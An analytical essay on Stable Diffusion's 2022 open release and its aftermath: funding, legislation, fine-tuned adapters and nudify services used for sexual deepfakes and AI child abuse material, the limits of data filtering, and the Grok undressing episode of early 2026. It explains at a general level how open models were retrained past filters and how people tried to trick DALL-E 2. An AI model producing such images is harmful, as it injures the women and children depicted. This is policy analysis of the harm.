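Investors reacted first. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, reconstructed the investment deal from interviews and internal documents. About ten days after the first beta in early August, someone at Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque that it was surprising how few companies with large AI models were truly open source. Within another ten days, Mostaque was telling people he had an offer.

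Coatue agreed in September to invest $50 million in Stability AI at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, then joined, and the deal closed on 19 September with $101 million invested at a valuation of $1 billion. Weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued Stability AI at $100 million, and the company had been behind on its bills for Amazon's computers. The typical start-up at that stage was worth about $12 million.

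In her letter to the White House, Anna Eshoo cited reports that Stability AI had published the model to attract funding. The company needed money, but it had announced on 10 August that it would release the model publicly, before Coatue got in touch, so it wasn't responding to Coatue's offer. Mostaque may have expected openness to attract investors as well as users, and it did attract both.

It is harder to show that the deal drew money into other companies. Jasper, which sells software that writes marketing copy, raised $125 million in October, but it had little to do with open image models. Tech Brew, using data from the research firm PitchBook, put investment in generative AI at $1.3 billion through late November, 15 per cent more than a year earlier. That increase of about $170 million is less than Stability AI and Jasper raised together, so the rest of the field attracted slightly less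 money than the year before, at a time when investment was falling generally.

The New York Times' *A New Area of AI Booms* gives a more dramatic comparison from the same firm, with investors putting at least $1.37 billion into generative AI in 2022, almost as much as in the previous five years combined. Both comparisons can be true if most of the earlier money came in 2021. In that case, the surge began before DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Investment in 2023 is also weak evidence of Stable Diffusion's effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and investors then had a much bigger success to copy.

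Investors' enthusiasm for Stability AI did not last. The company gave its models away while it looked for something to sell, and in 2023 investors declined to fund another large round. Coatue demanded that October that Mostaque step down, and he did so in March 2024. The company's difficulties in the 18 months after the first deal weakened the case that releasing models for free is profitable.

### Eshoo's letter to the White House

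Eshoo's letter was an early attempt to use government power against the release. Ryan Khurana, who criticised it for the Foundation for American Innovation, dates it to 22 September 2022, a month after the weights became public. In the text published by Vote Smart, she cited generated pictures in chat rooms of badly beaten Asian women, as well as the pornography on 4chan. She thought users were probably also making sexual images of real children, but acknowledged that nobody could know how many.

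She asked the national security adviser and the White House science office to use their existing powers, including export controls, and to tell her what other powers they needed, but she did not propose a new law. She compared AI to nuclear information, which can be used for both energy and weapons. She also supported a public research cloud, which would give outsiders access to computing and AI without requiring every developer to publish its models.

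Export controls were a poor fit because people around the world already had copies, and American export rules generally exempt software that its owner has published. When the Commerce Department issued controls on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, it exempted open ones, and the next administration abandoned the rule that May. On 18 October 2022, Eshoo wrote to the same officials about AI and biological weapons, and cited Stable Diffusion as an example of what happens when developers release models without safeguards, DataGuidance reported.

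### Whether a delay would have given the law time

Casper and colleagues argued that a later release would have helped regulation keep up. It would have if lawmakers were working to their own timetable, because a delay would have given them time to finish before the abuse started. But if lawmakers act only once they see victims, a delay would have postponed the law along with the abuse.

The five years before Stable Diffusion count against the first view. Sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, had been spreading since 2017, so Congress had had plenty of time to act. In September 2022 the Washington Post found laws against distributing deepfakes in California and Virginia but no federal one. Maarten Sap, one of the researchers who had tested DALL-E 2 for OpenAI, told the paper that the United States was "really behind".

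In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school made fake nude pictures of several classmates. One of the girls and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

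In July 2022, the month before Stable Diffusion's release, the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, recommended that the offence of sharing intimate images should cover altered ones. Parliament included this in the Online Safety Act 2023, and the offence took effect in England and Wales on 31 January 2024. Earlier deepfakes had prompted this work, so it would probably have happened at about the same time without Stable Diffusion.

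The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported a rise in AI-generated material. In February 2025, ministers announced a new offence that would cover possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to produce it, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The images themselves were already illegal, because Britain had extended its law to realistic computer-made images of this kind in 1994, but the law had no way to deal with people who made or distributed the tools.

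In March 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on violence against women that would make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, also became law in 2024. Its list of banned practices did not include "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Legislators added these apps to the list in 2026, after a scandal over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

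The laws against sharing mostly grew out of earlier abuse, at least in Europe, while the laws aimed at tools came after people had seen what the new tools did. A later release would have helped with the laws against sharing and probably delayed many of the laws aimed at tools.

The table is based on the assumption most favorable to Casper and colleagues, that every law would have arrived on the same date no matter how late the release was. It uses delays of seven months, the middle of the estimated range, and 14 months, the upper end.

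| Rule | In effect | Months after the actual release | After a 7-month delay | After a 14-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of sharing, including deepfakes | January 2024 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Take It Down Act, criminal offence | May 2025 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Take It Down Act, removal by platforms | May 2026 | 45 | 38 | 31 |
| EU ban on nudification apps | December 2026 | 51 | 44 | 37 |

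Even then, American victims would have waited more than two years for a federal offence after a seven-month delay. The benefit shrinks if lawmakers would have moved later too. If h is the share of the delay that they would have passed on to the law, a delay of Δ months shortens the wait by

(1 − h) × Δ

A seven-month delay gains three and a half months of legal protection if h is one half, but none if lawmakers respond only to harm, which makes h equal to 1.

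h may have been below 1 even for the later laws, because ChatGPT made AI a political subject during the winter of 2022–23, regardless of what happened with image generators. If a model had been released in the spring of 2023, legislators would already have been holding hearings on AI, and it might have taken fewer victims to persuade them. But Cruz didn't introduce his bill until the summer of 2024, well after ChatGPT had drawn Congress's attention to AI.

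A law can influence a release only if it exists beforehand. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to concentrate on the companies that first develop a capability, because these are few and need a lot of money, which makes them easier to regulate than everyone who copies them. The Take It Down Act and the British offences mostly deal with people and companies that come after the original developer. The Act punishes publication and puts duties on platforms, and the British offence on tools covers only tools designed for child abuse imagery. If all these laws had been in force in August 2022, Stability AI and its partners could still have published a general-purpose model. The 2025 Arkansas law on developers' safeguards would have given them more reason to hesitate.

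## How the open model came to be used for sexual images of real people and children

In the months after Stable Diffusion's release, other people each added a piece that helped turn it into a tool for making sexual images of a particular woman or child, though it had not been released for that purpose. Abusers also had older tools to choose from.

### Sexual fakes before 2022

Long before image generators, people made sexual fakes by pasting a face onto someone else's body in Photoshop. That took time and experience, as Kamachee and colleagues note in their history of these tools. From 2017, hobbyists circulated free face-swapping programs, which replaced the face in a sexual video with the victim's. The results could be convincing, but the programs were hard to use and could only alter existing footage. Another program, DeepNude, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It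 did not work on men, because its makers had trained it on pictures of women.

Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, count nearly 200 programs, built on tools of this kind, that let someone with no technical skill "nudify" a photograph within minutes. They also cite more than 1,700 sellers who make fakes to order and a sexual deepfake website that had drawn over a billion views by 2023. Some of this growth came after Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, so these figures do not measure what existed just before it. But face-swapping and DeepNude are older than Stable Diffusion and work without it.

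Pictures from the older tools often look fake. Ding and Suresh think this matters less than people assume, because obvious fakes still damage victims' health, reputation and relationships. They cite a study in which people judged sexual deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional. If they are right, newer models did more harm by being easier to use than by being more realistic.

### What the open model added

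Stable Diffusion made a new picture from a description within seconds, so users no longer needed an existing scene to alter. According to Kamachee and colleagues, earlier tools required skill, were slow and inflexible, and produced unevenly realistic results. The open model reduced all four limitations.

At first, Stable Diffusion was not much use for making sexual images of private people. An image model can draw a named person only if its training data included many captioned pictures of them, which in practice means celebrities. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of images, removed this limit. DreamBooth and similar methods needed only a handful of photographs, which many people have on social media and which can also come from a school yearbook or family album. Illustrators use the same methods to keep a character's appearance consistent across pictures.

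Other volunteers wrote simple interfaces that let people use the model without typing commands, and published versions further trained on pornography. Kamachee and colleagues regard this later work, more than the base model, as the breakthrough that made abuse widespread. This does not absolve the original developers, because the later work required the model's weights.

### From base model to paid service

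A developer publishes a base model. Someone else then fine-tunes it for a style, a kind of scene or a person's face, and usually saves the result as an adapter, a small add-on file for the base model.

Adapters are small because they store only a correction to the model. A table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. The adapter leaves that table unchanged and adds a correction calculated from two smaller tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold only 16,000 numbers. A home computer can train an adapter, and people can share the file as easily as a few photographs.

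The makers of adapters upload them to hosting sites for others to download. Kamachee and colleagues describe developers and hosting sites as bottlenecks because they are few, while a great many people modify models or use the results. But a host may remove a file too late to stop it spreading. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined 1,451 openly sexual models whose links circulated on a forum. Nearly all the links led to one archive, which collects models that other sites have taken down. Of the models there, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

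Some websites and apps let people make fake nudes without knowing anything about the underlying models. A customer uploads a photograph, pays a small amount, and gets back the image. In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the research firm Graphika, Lakatos (2023) describes how a trade in made-to-order images on niche forums became an automated business with its own marketing. He identified 34 providers whose websites received more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Kamachee and colleagues, citing the same research, add that spam links advertising such services had increased by more than 2,000 per cent since the start of that year.

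Traffic measures interest in the websites. Some of the 24 million visitors will have followed a spam link and left, others will have made hundreds of pictures, and anyone who tried several of the websites may be counted more than once. The figure also does not show which technology the providers used. Ding and Suresh link the nudifying programs mainly to face-swapping and DeepNude, whereas Kamachee and colleagues, who include Ding, write that the tools built around Stable Diffusion enabled dozens of such applications. Both accounts are plausible, since the older services had good reason to switch to a better free model. The evidence therefore does not support attributing all 24 million visitors, or any particular share of them, to the August 2022 release.

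Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, based on monitoring from August 2025 to March 2026, found that the services were still multiplying and adapting despite the new laws.

### Downloadable models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the fine-tuned models that uploaders to one popular hosting site had tagged as depicting a celebrity. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four-fifths of the models were adapters of the kind described above.

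The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts uploaded the models. One account had published 975 models, while half had published only one.

The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer what the models were for. About 14.5 per cent of the models had a tag that suggested sexual use, but only a few dozen were openly tagged as nude. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many models were used for pornography. A suggestive tag does not prove that anyone used a model that way, and uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags because the site banned sexual depictions of real people. Download counts also don't show how many pictures people made, since someone might download a model and never use it, or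 use it every day for a year.

For the second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 models from two sites, all named after either Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open image model released in August 2024. They labelled each by hand and found about 2,080 that depicted identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. The sample was not random, because it left out rarely downloaded models, but the imbalance is too large for the sampling to explain. Among the 100 most downloaded models in the first part, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

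| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Depicting identifiable people | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Openly advertised as sexual | 411 (3.7%) | 208 (4.8%) |

More than nine in ten of the Stable Diffusion models in this sample did not depict a real person, which supports the view that most people adapted the model for harmless purposes. It is also hard to blame the 2022 release for all of the 34,439, because uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. A large part of the total therefore likely depends on Flux, though Hawkins and colleagues did not divide it by base model.

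The study also has no baseline, because the site opened only in November 2022 and the first celebrity model appeared there that same month. This shows only that people were ready to upload such models within three months of Stable Diffusion's release.

Of the 810 Stable Diffusion models that depicted real people, 11 were on Hugging Face and 799 were on the other hosting site. Hugging Face's rules forbid models of people who have not consented. The other site prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit the models that could make them. The sites attract different users, so the rules may not explain all of the difference. Hugging Face also hosted 186 Flux models of real people, far more than its 11 for Stable Diffusion.

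### One forum in early 2026

Cui and colleagues studied the pictures themselves. For 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they collected everything posted on the section of an anonymous forum where users ask others to make sexual images. They used software to pick out the sexual images, then those that AI had generated, and finally real photographs in which AI had removed the clothing. They also counted all 8,203 videos, after checking 200 by hand and finding that over 98 per cent were AI-generated sexual content. The total was 24,105 items.

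By one count, 55.8 per cent of the items depicted people who were not celebrities. The program that made this distinction was right on 88 of 100 test images, so the exact figure is uncertain. The share was higher among the 16,876 requests, about three-quarters of which were for people who were not celebrities. Many of these were apparently people the requesters knew. Some of the people who made the pictures asked for the victim's name and her relationship to the requester.

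Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8 per cent with 4.7 per cent in earlier research and conclude that abuse has shifted from public figures to ordinary people. Some shift is very likely, since a single photograph is now enough to make such an image. But part of the difference comes from the choice of site, because the earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, while the forum had no such rule.

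Most requests went unanswered. The researchers matched 22.6 per cent of them to a result, though the true share is probably higher because their software had to recognise the same face in both pictures. Sixty-one named users posted about a fifth of all the items, and one of them posted 780. Even in 2026, most people making requests could not make the pictures themselves, so it still took some skill, though less than before.

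To find out which models people had used, Cui and colleagues relied on a commercial detector that ranks the most likely sources of an image. It attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family (the paper also gives 42.7 per cent) and 15.3 per cent to Flux. It classified each video by a majority vote across five frames, and attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

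These attributions are less certain than they look. Cui and colleagues chose the detector because it had performed best at distinguishing generated pictures from real ones, which is a different task from identifying which model made a picture. Fine-tuning may also blur the traces that a detector looks for. The 42.4 per cent figure excludes the 2,363 edited photographs because the detector often classified them as real.

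The "Stable Diffusion family" also includes SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023. The detector attributed 36.4 per cent of the celebrity images and 18.2 per cent of the others to SDXL. That puts SDXL at 25 to 28 per cent of all the fully generated images and other versions of Stable Diffusion at 14 to 17 per cent, depending on how many of the edited photographs showed celebrities. The table converts these shares into numbers of items. It also gives a second count, which is surely too high because it assumes people made every edited photograph with the same models.

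| Models included | Fully generated images | Share of all 24,105 items | Share if all edited photographs are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion without SDXL | 1,900 to 2,400 | 8 to 10% | 18 to 20% |
| Stable Diffusion with SDXL | about 5,700 | 24% | 34% |

The versions released in 2022 therefore account directly for perhaps a tenth, and at most about a fifth, of what circulated on this forum three and a half years later. Even this may be slightly high, because the first row could include later versions besides SDXL.

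Videos lower the share because few people could have made them with a 2022 image model alone. Kamachee and colleagues got a different ranking for video when they counted search results on three sexual forums in October 2025. Stability AI's video model, Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 46 per cent of the results and Wan for 40 per cent. But the count included old mentions, and most of the content may not have depicted real people, so the detector's result is better evidence of what people were using in 2026.

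The study is the most direct evidence available of what people make when nobody restricts whom they can target, but one forum does not represent all abuse. The study did not cover private groups or paid services, and people who post on a board devoted to such requests are hardly typical.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the American reporting service for child sexual exploitation. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the 2025 increase came from one company checking its training data.

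Amazon had scanned billions of publicly available files before training its own models and reported anything that might be CSAM. These reports made up 1.1 million of the total. After human review, Amazon found that 99.6 per cent were false alarms. It confirmed 4,376 files from the public web as CSAM and withdrew the other reports. Amazon said it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material.

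In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78 per cent of the reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025 involved no generated images. Newspapers and senators had taken the figures as a flood of such images, partly because the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box. Pfefferkorn explains that companies may tick it because they found a generated picture, blocked a written request, or found old photographs in a training set.

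NCMEC has since broken down the total for 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users employing AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say more | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
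| Other companies finding CSAM in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | over 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports, across three of these categories, of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. That is the best figure for 2025, and it is still alarming, but it is about an eighth of the figure reported in the news.

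The figure for 2024 may have a similar problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, though it is unclear how many had the AI box ticked. If all of them did, excluding them would leave about 36,000 reports, nearly eight times the 2023 figure instead of fourteen times.

None of these totals measures the use of Stable Diffusion. Nearly all reports come from companies describing what they found on their own services. A person who generates pictures at home appears in the totals only after sharing them on a platform that detects them. The totals therefore cover abuse of online services much better than abuse of downloaded models, the kind the 2022 release made possible.

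NCMEC's count of actual files is more useful. Its staff have classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated since 2023, compared with 61.8 million files of all kinds that companies reported in 2025 alone. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, which is a minimum because police identify only some of the children in such images. In many of the identified cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

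The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts the material that its analysts find and confirm as illegal. In 2025 it confirmed 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported that AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362 per cent. The increase is real and serious, but the percentage is so large because the 2024 count was so small.

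| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | 6,310 |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |

The 2024 image count follows from the two-year total of 15,036 items in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. On these figures, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply. IWF analysts believe that some offenders moved from images to videos when open video models became available. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported that images rose again in 2026 and by June had passed the total for all of 2025.

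The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In 2025, all 8,029 items came from 491 reports, so finding a single large collection can change the year's total. AI-generated material remains a relatively small part of the CSAM that the IWF deals with, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026).

Of the child-protection organisations, only Thorn, an American non-profit, gives much evidence about which model offenders used. It studied a sample of online communities dedicated to child abuse and reported its findings in a 2024 case study, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. Models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version Runway published, were the most popular means of generating sexual abuse images of children in those communities. Many of these models had been trained further on adult pornography.

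Photorealistic AI images made up around 1 per cent of the CSAM files in Thorn's sample, both in June 2023 and in a later update. Even so, Thorn points out that investigators may lose time looking for a child who does not exist, or mistake a real child for a generated one. Offenders also make new images of children whose past abuse is on record, which harms those victims again.

### How much abuse the release added

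In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what people could already do with other technology. Under their framework, an analyst should name the threat, describe the risk and defences that existed without open models, and then show what risk the models added. The analyst should also consider how easily society can defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

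In its simplest form, the addition is

added abuse = N × (1 − s)

where N is the number of abusive images people made with the model and s is the share they would have made anyway with something else. If people made 1,000 images and would have made 600 of them with a face-swapping program, the model added 400. Nobody has measured either quantity for Stable Diffusion. The evidence does suggest that s was different for different kinds of abuse.

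A large share of the sexual images of celebrities would probably have been made without the open model. Face-swapping had served that market since 2017, pictures of celebrities were plentiful, and sellers would do the work for a fee. The share was lower for private adults, because the older tools needed more skill or more photographs, but it was well above zero, since nudifying programs already worked from a single photograph of a woman. The open model made the results more convincing and more varied, and probably brought in people who would not have bothered before.

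The open model probably added the most, in proportion, to child sexual abuse material. Older tools could alter existing pictures but could not easily produce a realistic new scene. Offenders in the communities Thorn studied chose models based on version 1.5 even though older software was free and familiar, which is good evidence that the new models gave them something they had lacked. Their choice does not show how much of the material was additional, because some of these offenders had already been making or collecting other abusive images.

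Existing defences were weak in both cases. Few laws covered sexual deepfakes in 2022, and hosting sites had not yet had to deal with models made to generate images of real people. The open release does worse than a closed service on this part of the framework because nobody could recall the files. Closed services can also fail badly, as Grok did around the start of 2026.

Less of this abuse can be attributed to Stable Diffusion's release because a comparable open model would probably have appeared six to eight months later. The release's effect also fades over time. Alibaba would probably have published Wan, its open video model, whether or not Stable Diffusion had come out in August 2022, so the release probably did not make today's videos seven months more advanced.

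There is also an indirect effect in the other direction, which none of the measurements captures. The hosting site that Hawkins and colleagues studied opened three months after the release, and its users later shared adapters for Flux and Wan there. The interfaces, the habit of sharing models of real people and the archive of deleted models also outlasted the model they developed around.

How much of the abuse can fairly be traced to the 2022 release therefore depends on the period and the kind of abuse. In 2023 and the first half of 2024, before Flux came out, the release was probably the largest single source of AI-generated CSAM and of downloadable models of real people. For the paid nudifying services, the evidence does not support any percentage. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026, about 8 to 20 per cent of the items could be traced directly to the release. If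 half of the people who made them would otherwise have used another tool, the release added only 4 to 10 per cent.

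## Whether data filtering or closed access would have prevented the abuse

Stable Diffusion's licence and safety classifier did little to prevent this abuse. A developer cannot enforce a licence on copies it cannot see, and anyone with a copy can remove the classifier. Kamachee and colleagues also found no report that the beta testers had looked for ways to make sexual images of real people, so the large trial before the release did not make up for these weaknesses.

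The developers could have trained the model without sexual images, kept it on their own computers, or opened access more slowly. Stability AI filtered its training data three months later, and OpenAI was already running a closed service. These two cases provide some evidence of how well such choices work.

### The filtered version

For version 2.0, Stability AI again trained on images from LAION-5B but left out those that LAION's classifier marked as sexual. Microsoft Azure's page for version 2.1 lists the threshold as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the developers discarded many images that were probably harmless. They could have filtered images by LAION's scores before the August release too.

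Kamachee and colleagues regard the result as a success for filtering. They searched a popular hosting site for sexual images and for fine-tuned models based on each series. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | 1.x | 2.x | 1.x compared with 2.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 1,401 times |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 times |
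| Sexual models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 times |
| Ordinary models | about 76,000 | about 930 | about 80 times |

The first two rows look overwhelming, but the 2.x series also had about 80 times fewer ordinary models. A missing ability to make pornography does not stop anyone from adapting a model for landscapes or cartoons. The gap in sexual models is therefore the product of two differences:

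199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

The site had 81 times as many ordinary models based on 1.x as on 2.x, and the ratio of sexual to ordinary models was 2.45 times as high for 1.x. If 2.x had attracted as many ordinary models as 1.x and kept its own ratio of 0.20, the site would have had about 15,000 sexual models based on it. That is 59 per cent fewer than for 1.x, a large reduction but far smaller than the 199-fold difference.

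The image hits are harder to interpret because Kamachee and colleagues give no count of ordinary images. They added up the results for three search words, so an image could count more than once, and one search for 1.x reached the site's display limit of 100,000. Per model of any kind, 1.x had about 14 times as many sexual image hits as 2.x. This suggests that filtering had a larger effect than the model counts show, though the number of models is a rough guide to how many images people make. None of the counts separates abuse of real people from other sexual content.

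The filtering also caused some of 2.0's unpopularity. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported criticism from users, and Kamachee and colleagues quote one who wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles. According to Fortune, those weaknesses came from a separate change in how the model encoded prompts.

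The filter did hurt ordinary users, however. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had removed many pictures of people, which made it harder to generate people. Within weeks of releasing 2.0, the company loosened the filter, trained the model further and released it as 2.1. The counts for 2.x include that version, so the fix did not win users back.

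By then people had little reason to switch to 2.x. Version 1.x was free and already on their computers, and it had a growing collection of adapters that did not work with 2.x. People switched later, when newer models offered better pictures. Of the 4,216 fine-tuned models whose links circulated on the forum Cui and colleagues studied, 35.9 per cent were based on SDXL and 29.5 per cent on Flux.

A filtered model could therefore probably have kept its users if it had come out first, since no comparable open model was likely for another six to eight months. But the 59 per cent probably overestimates how much it would have prevented. People who wanted sexual images could ignore 2.x because they had 1.x. Without 1.x, more of them would have worked on retraining the filtered model.

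### Wan and the effect of fine-tuning

People may still abuse a filtered model if it has no better rival, as they did with Wan, an open video model. Alibaba reported that it had used automatic scores to filter inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data, but it gave no details and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them. People used Wan to make most of the abusive videos on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied. These researchers note that users can fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content.

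Much of this is due to Wan's general popularity. On the hosting site, Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos that Kamachee and colleagues attributed to open models, but also for 91 per cent of the ordinary ones. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan had 40 per cent of the search hits on sexual forums and 16 per cent on ordinary ones. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, but people who wanted to make videos also had a good reason to retrain Wan, whereas hardly anyone had one to retrain Stable Diffusion 2.0.

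An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without any in its training data. Removing either kind of picture should make this harder. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training small models of the Stable Diffusion 1.x design from scratch, with and without pictures of children. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses.

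Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a similar stand-in to show that models can combine concepts learned separately. They trained models on pictures of blond people and on separate pictures of people in glasses. The models could then draw blond people in glasses, although no training image showed both features together.

In Creţu and colleagues' study, the best automatic method missed about 6 per cent of the pictures of children in a test dataset and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. At that miss rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data were also worse at generating related subjects, such as playgrounds and young women.

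Filtering did make the target harder to produce, but not by much. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues found that 12 attempts gave a 95 per cent chance of at least one success with the best-performing filtered model, which corresponds to a success rate (r) of about 22 per cent per attempt. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could restore the ability even when the filter had missed nothing. The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering out images of children give closed models limited protection and open models none.

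Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children, partly because sexual conduct is harder to define. Stability AI had instead filtered out sexual images, which also protects adults, so the study's figures do not measure how well the filter in version 2.0 worked. But the study's result on fine-tuning probably applies to version 2.0 too, and it cites research in which 2.x models still produced explicit images.

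Others are more hopeful about data filtering. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that careful selection of training data makes a model harder to tamper with, but the study it cites tested language models. Kamachee and colleagues accept that nobody fully understands how filtering affects later fine-tuning in image generators. They still think filtering makes misuse substantially harder, because someone must first teach the model a new ability.

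Part of the disagreement is over whom a filter has to stop. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering against someone who could and would retrain a model, but most people who asked for pictures on the forum apparently could not make their own. A filter stops those people only until someone with more skill retrains the model and publishes it, unless hosting sites block access to it.

Volunteers had trained 1.x further on pornography within months, even though its original training data contained sexual images. They would have had more reason to do so with a filtered model. Filtering in August 2022 would probably have delayed much of the abuse by some months and reduced it somewhat afterwards. It would also have taken little extra effort, because the team had the scores and had to train the model anyway.

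### DALL-E 2 and Grok

Kamachee and colleagues searched for evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of real people on a large scale and found none, although other researchers got some sexual images past its safeguards. Casper and colleagues read posts by users who had tried to trick the system into making pornography, failed, and often lost their accounts.

But DALL-E 2 had the same advantage as Stable Diffusion 2.0, because anyone who wanted sexual images could go elsewhere. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in KQED's *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* a month after the release. His group had Stable Diffusion running within an hour. He said OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore", because the system with the fewest rules is the one that counts. That is true for people willing to switch, but OpenAI's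 precautions still kept its own service from adding much to the problem.

A closed service with weak safeguards can still cause harm on a large scale. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, many people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

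CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children. Sampling error alone means the number for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, but it hardly affects the 3 million estimate.

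CCDH's count of 3 million sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear, The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million is therefore not a count of NCII. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as CSAM, but some of them may not meet the legal definition.

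The exact number is uncertain, but other counts also suggest that it was very large. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. A researcher cited by Kamachee and colleagues counted 7,751 sexualised images in what they call the peak hour, which is fewer than the average of about 11,400 an hour that CCDH's estimate implies.

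Grok reached this scale quickly because it was built into a large social network and users needed neither skill nor a graphics card. xAI had also chosen to allow more sexual content than its competitors. Musk reposted generated pictures of people in bikinis, including some of himself.

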